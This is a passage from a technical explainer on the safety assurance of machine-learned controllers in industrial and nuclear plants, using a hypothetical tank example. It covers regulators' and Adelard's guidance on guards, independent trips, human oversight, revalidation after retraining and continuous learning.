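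British regulators also expect risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which is a stricter test than being tolerable. Safe limits on the controller's output meet only the weaker test, a point Adelard makes with its comparison to a random number generator. For the tank, the learned controller with its guard led to about 0.0012 overflows a year, compared with 0.0005 under PID control. At £50 million for each overflow, the difference costs an average of £35,000 a year. Energy savings above that amount would not by themselves justify the extra risk, because ALARP gives safety more weight than money. The simplest solution would be to improve the trip until the total risk was no higher than under PID control.

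### Classes of deployment

In its *Route Map*, Adelard groups possible uses of AI by how well the rest of the plant can bound the component.

| Class | What limits the harm | Example or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | The component has no safety function, or constraints keep it from affecting one | Predicting which parts need maintenance |
| Safety-related and well bounded | Hard limits on the output, and monitors that detect most failures | Limited control behind a guard, or a learned trip with a conventional backup |
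| Safety-related and hard to bound | Low consequences or a safe state, since monitors may miss failures | An autonomous system whose decisions a simpler model can veto |
| Safety-critical but constrained | Strict restrictions on how engineers design and use the AI | No full autonomy without effective human supervision |

Adelard warns against treating these as fixed levels, because the difficulty also depends on how well engineers can understand and test the component. Its first example, maintenance prediction, is in the lowest class, yet in the three regulators' turbine example, maintenance advice from an AI system caused extra reactor trips. An application should not be put in the lowest class just because it moves no equipment.

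Owners will want that class because its requirements for the AI itself are the lightest. Adelard therefore requires anyone who claims that an AI system has no impact on safety functions to make a "tangible argument for non-interference" that covers independence of failures and the effect of each failure on the plant. Adelard does not specify what evidence would count as tangible. A reasonable reading is that the owner needs more than a statement in a design document and must provide something a reviewer can inspect or repeat, such as a cable trace or a trip test.

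The tank's learned controller falls between the first two classes. It performs no safety function, and the owner can show by inspection that it has no path to the trip. But it can create demands on the protection system, so the owner also has to provide the limits and the guard required for the second class.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) lists both studies as commissioned research, so they are not regulatory policy. It describes good practice for AI in the nuclear sector as still emerging. Adelard places the industry early in its first phase of work. It suggests regulators might accept the first low-integrity systems within one to five years, and critical ones within three to ten.

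### What regulators have said themselves

In the sandbox, British regulators and nuclear companies spent seven months working through two proposed uses of AI, with no approval decision at stake. One would find defects in X-ray images of welds, and the other would help characterise and sort nuclear waste. Both used fixed models trained on labelled images, so the findings apply only indirectly to a controller that acts continuously on a plant.

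ONR reports no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, though whether they meet the requirements will depend on the detailed design. It finds that the wider system often needs protection in case the AI fails. In the waste-sorting proposal, for example, the AI currently identifies items with about 80% accuracy, whereas the present manual process sends no items to the wrong place. A separate gamma detector, which contains no AI, would check the radioactivity of the items that the AI identifies.

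This is the same arrangement as a conventional trip behind a learned controller, and it raises the same question about independence. If the detector examines only the items the AI picked out, it cannot catch any the AI overlooked. The owner would have to pass every item in front of the detector or catch the omissions another way.

The 2024 paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC gives more direct advice on architecture, although its disclaimer states that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. The regulators suggest restricting the data that reaches the AI, using conventional systems to limit its inputs and outputs, and isolating it from other equipment, so that an owner may be able to trust the architecture instead of the AI. They also want the boundary around the AI to handle errors, so that a malformed message from the AI cannot trigger an unsafe action.

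They also recommend dividing an AI system into modules with separate functions. For the tank, one learned module could forecast the morning withdrawal and another could choose the feed. Engineers could then compare the forecast with what customers drew off and trace a bad command to one module or the other, whereas with a single large network they would see only the command.

The IAEA's 2025 report on AI in nuclear power is less specific on this subject. ONR describes it as a broad introduction to current uses, data, managing AI over its lifetime, explainability and the human interface. In April 2026 the IAEA was still preparing a follow-up on safety and security. For now, the agency's 2016 guide to reactor instrumentation gives firmer advice on priority and separation, although it was not written with AI in mind.

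### Standards and European law

Adelard considers AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessing a system in use. The document closest to the tank's problem is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, which connects AI with functional safety, the discipline behind IEC 61508 and its safety integrity levels. As a technical report, it informs engineers but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC planned its successor, TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can include requirements.

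TR 5469 sorts AI by how it is used. Two of its categories cover AI outside the safety function. In one, the AI can still affect that function indirectly. In the other, segregation and limits on its behaviour prevent it from having any effect. The tank's controller belongs in the first category because it can increase the number of demands on the trip, even though the two aren't connected.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which binds manufacturers from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This rule could cover a learned trip on a machine, but it should not cover a learned controller beside a conventional trip, as long as the controller performs no safety function. The regulation also prohibits a control system with evolving behaviour from making a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. This requirement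 resembles the third claim in the tank's safety case.

The EU's AI Act places further duties on high-risk systems, including safety components used in supplying water, gas and electricity. The text adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or one whose failure endangers people or property. The second part of that definition might make a learned controller at a waterworks high-risk even if the plant has a separate trip. A sound argument for non-interference would help the owner show that a failure of the controller endangers nobody. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

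### Should a person have to approve the controller's actions?

The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies issued in December 2025 would limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. The three regulators put more weight on conventional systems that limit or override the AI, because greater autonomy may leave people too little time to respond. Adelard stands between them. It describes three degrees of oversight:

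- A person is in command, and the AI acts only on request.
- A person is in the loop and approves all or key decisions.
- A person is on the loop, supervising and stepping in when necessary.

It considers the second the most realistic for nuclear use, and the first suitable for more critical tasks or for introducing a new system. But it also warns that organisations often put people in the loop as a "liability sink", meaning that the person takes the blame for faults that nobody could reasonably have noticed in time.

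The tank's operator may have little time to intervene. At the fastest rise in the design basis, the level takes 75 s to go from the 3.5 m target to 4.25 m, the last point at which closing the controller's valve is certain to avoid a trip. In that time the operator has to notice the rise, decide that it is not part of a sensible plan, and act. Even HSE's typical figure of one failure in ten may be optimistic for an operator with other duties.

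Having an operator approve each command in advance would not solve this. If the controller sent one command a minute, the operator would have 1,440 to approve every day, nearly all of them correct, and would probably stop reading them. A command can also become dangerous after it is approved. Opening the feed at 3.5 m is reasonable while a customer is drawing liquid off, but it becomes dangerous if the customer closes the outlet half a minute later.

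The case for a person in the loop is stronger when faults are unforeseen and when the plant is slow, as at Yokkaichi, where operators had time to judge each recommendation during the trial. A person may also notice a smell, a leak or an unusual noise that no guard measures. The agencies' December guidance covers industrial plants in general, including some with no independent trip, where a person may be the only safeguard outside the AI.

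For the tank, the safety claim should rest on the trip, since no operator can match its speed or reliability. People should make the decisions that allow time for thought, such as resetting the trip, changing a setpoint, starting a bypass or installing a new version of the controller. They also need a way to take over and a rule for giving control back. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC ask designers to decide when and how control returns to the AI after someone intervenes. On the tank, one operator could switch the learned controller off without approval but should need a second person's agreement to switch it back on.

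### What has to be redone after retraining

Adelard wants the tests repeated whenever the controller is retrained, and the hazard analysis reviewed again if the tests reveal new errors. ONR says that not every change requires complete revalidation and recommends assessing the impact of each change. These positions are compatible if the safety case separates evidence about the controller from evidence about the equipment around it.

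| Evidence for the tank | After retraining the controller |
|---|---|
| Priority test and cable trace | Still valid if the connections are the same |
| Pipe restriction and worst-case peak | Still valid |
| Guard that closes the feed at 4.14 m | Still valid, because it responds to the level |
| Mathematical proof about the network's output | Repeat |
| Monitor's detection rate | Measure again with the new version |
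| Count of demands caused by the controller's commands | Start again |
| Operator exercises | Repeat if the screen or the controller's habits have changed |

The upper half of the table shows the practical benefit of separate equipment. An owner who relied on a proof about the network instead of a restriction in the pipe would have to rebuild the central part of the safety case every time.

Adelard warns that developers who keep adjusting a model in response to test results may fit it to the test cases. Suppose a controller fails in one scenario out of ten, so it has about a 12% chance of passing 20 in a row. If the owner trains 20 such versions and keeps whichever passes, the chance that at least one will pass is about 93%, even though every version still fails in one scenario out of ten. The final test therefore needs scenarios that nobody used in choosing the version, and the owner should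 record how many versions failed before one passed.

The owner also has to know which version of the controller is running, and to keep the training data, the training program and its settings so that engineers can reproduce the controller and investigate faults. If a supplier does the retraining, the contract has to provide for both, since ONR stresses that legal accountability stays with the plant's owner. If the supplier installed a new version without telling the owner, the safety case would still describe the old one.

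Evidence can become invalid even if the controller hasn't changed. Adelard explains that a trained model usually performs best on situations that were common in its training data, so claims about its performance depend on how often each situation occurs. If a new customer starts drawing from the tank at night, the demand rate may change while every reading stays within its old range. A replacement flow meter that reads 2% higher can have a similar effect. Either change should prompt the same impact assessment as retraining.

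A new version could start under tighter restrictions. ONR suggests applying strict controls while there is little evidence about an AI component, then relaxing them where experience shows they are unnecessarily burdensome. The tank's owner might limit the combined feed to 0.05 m³/s for the first month, which would lower the worst-case peak from 4.8 m to 4.7 m. As with Google's narrow operating range, the month's record would only partly support a claim about demands at full speed.

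### Continuous learning

These tasks never end for a controller that keeps learning in service. If ten tanks shared a controller that changed once a day, each version would run for only ten tank-days. Even with no demands on the protection system in that time, the owner could be 95% confident only that the demand rate was below about 109 a year per tank. If the controller changed every minute, no version would last long enough to test.

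Adelard would restrict continuous learning to applications that can tolerate any future behaviour of the AI. The tank partly meets this condition, because the pipe restriction and the trip's low fault rate keep overflows to about one in 100 years whatever the controller does, if wear from frequent trips is ignored. An owner who needed fewer overflows would have to make a claim about the demand rate, and could not support that claim for a controller that is always changing.

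The owner can keep most of the benefit by letting a copy of the controller learn from the tank's data on a separate computer. The version in service stays fixed until the owner has tested the new one and approved the change. The controller then adapts over weeks instead of hours, which is fast enough if the customers' habits change with the seasons.
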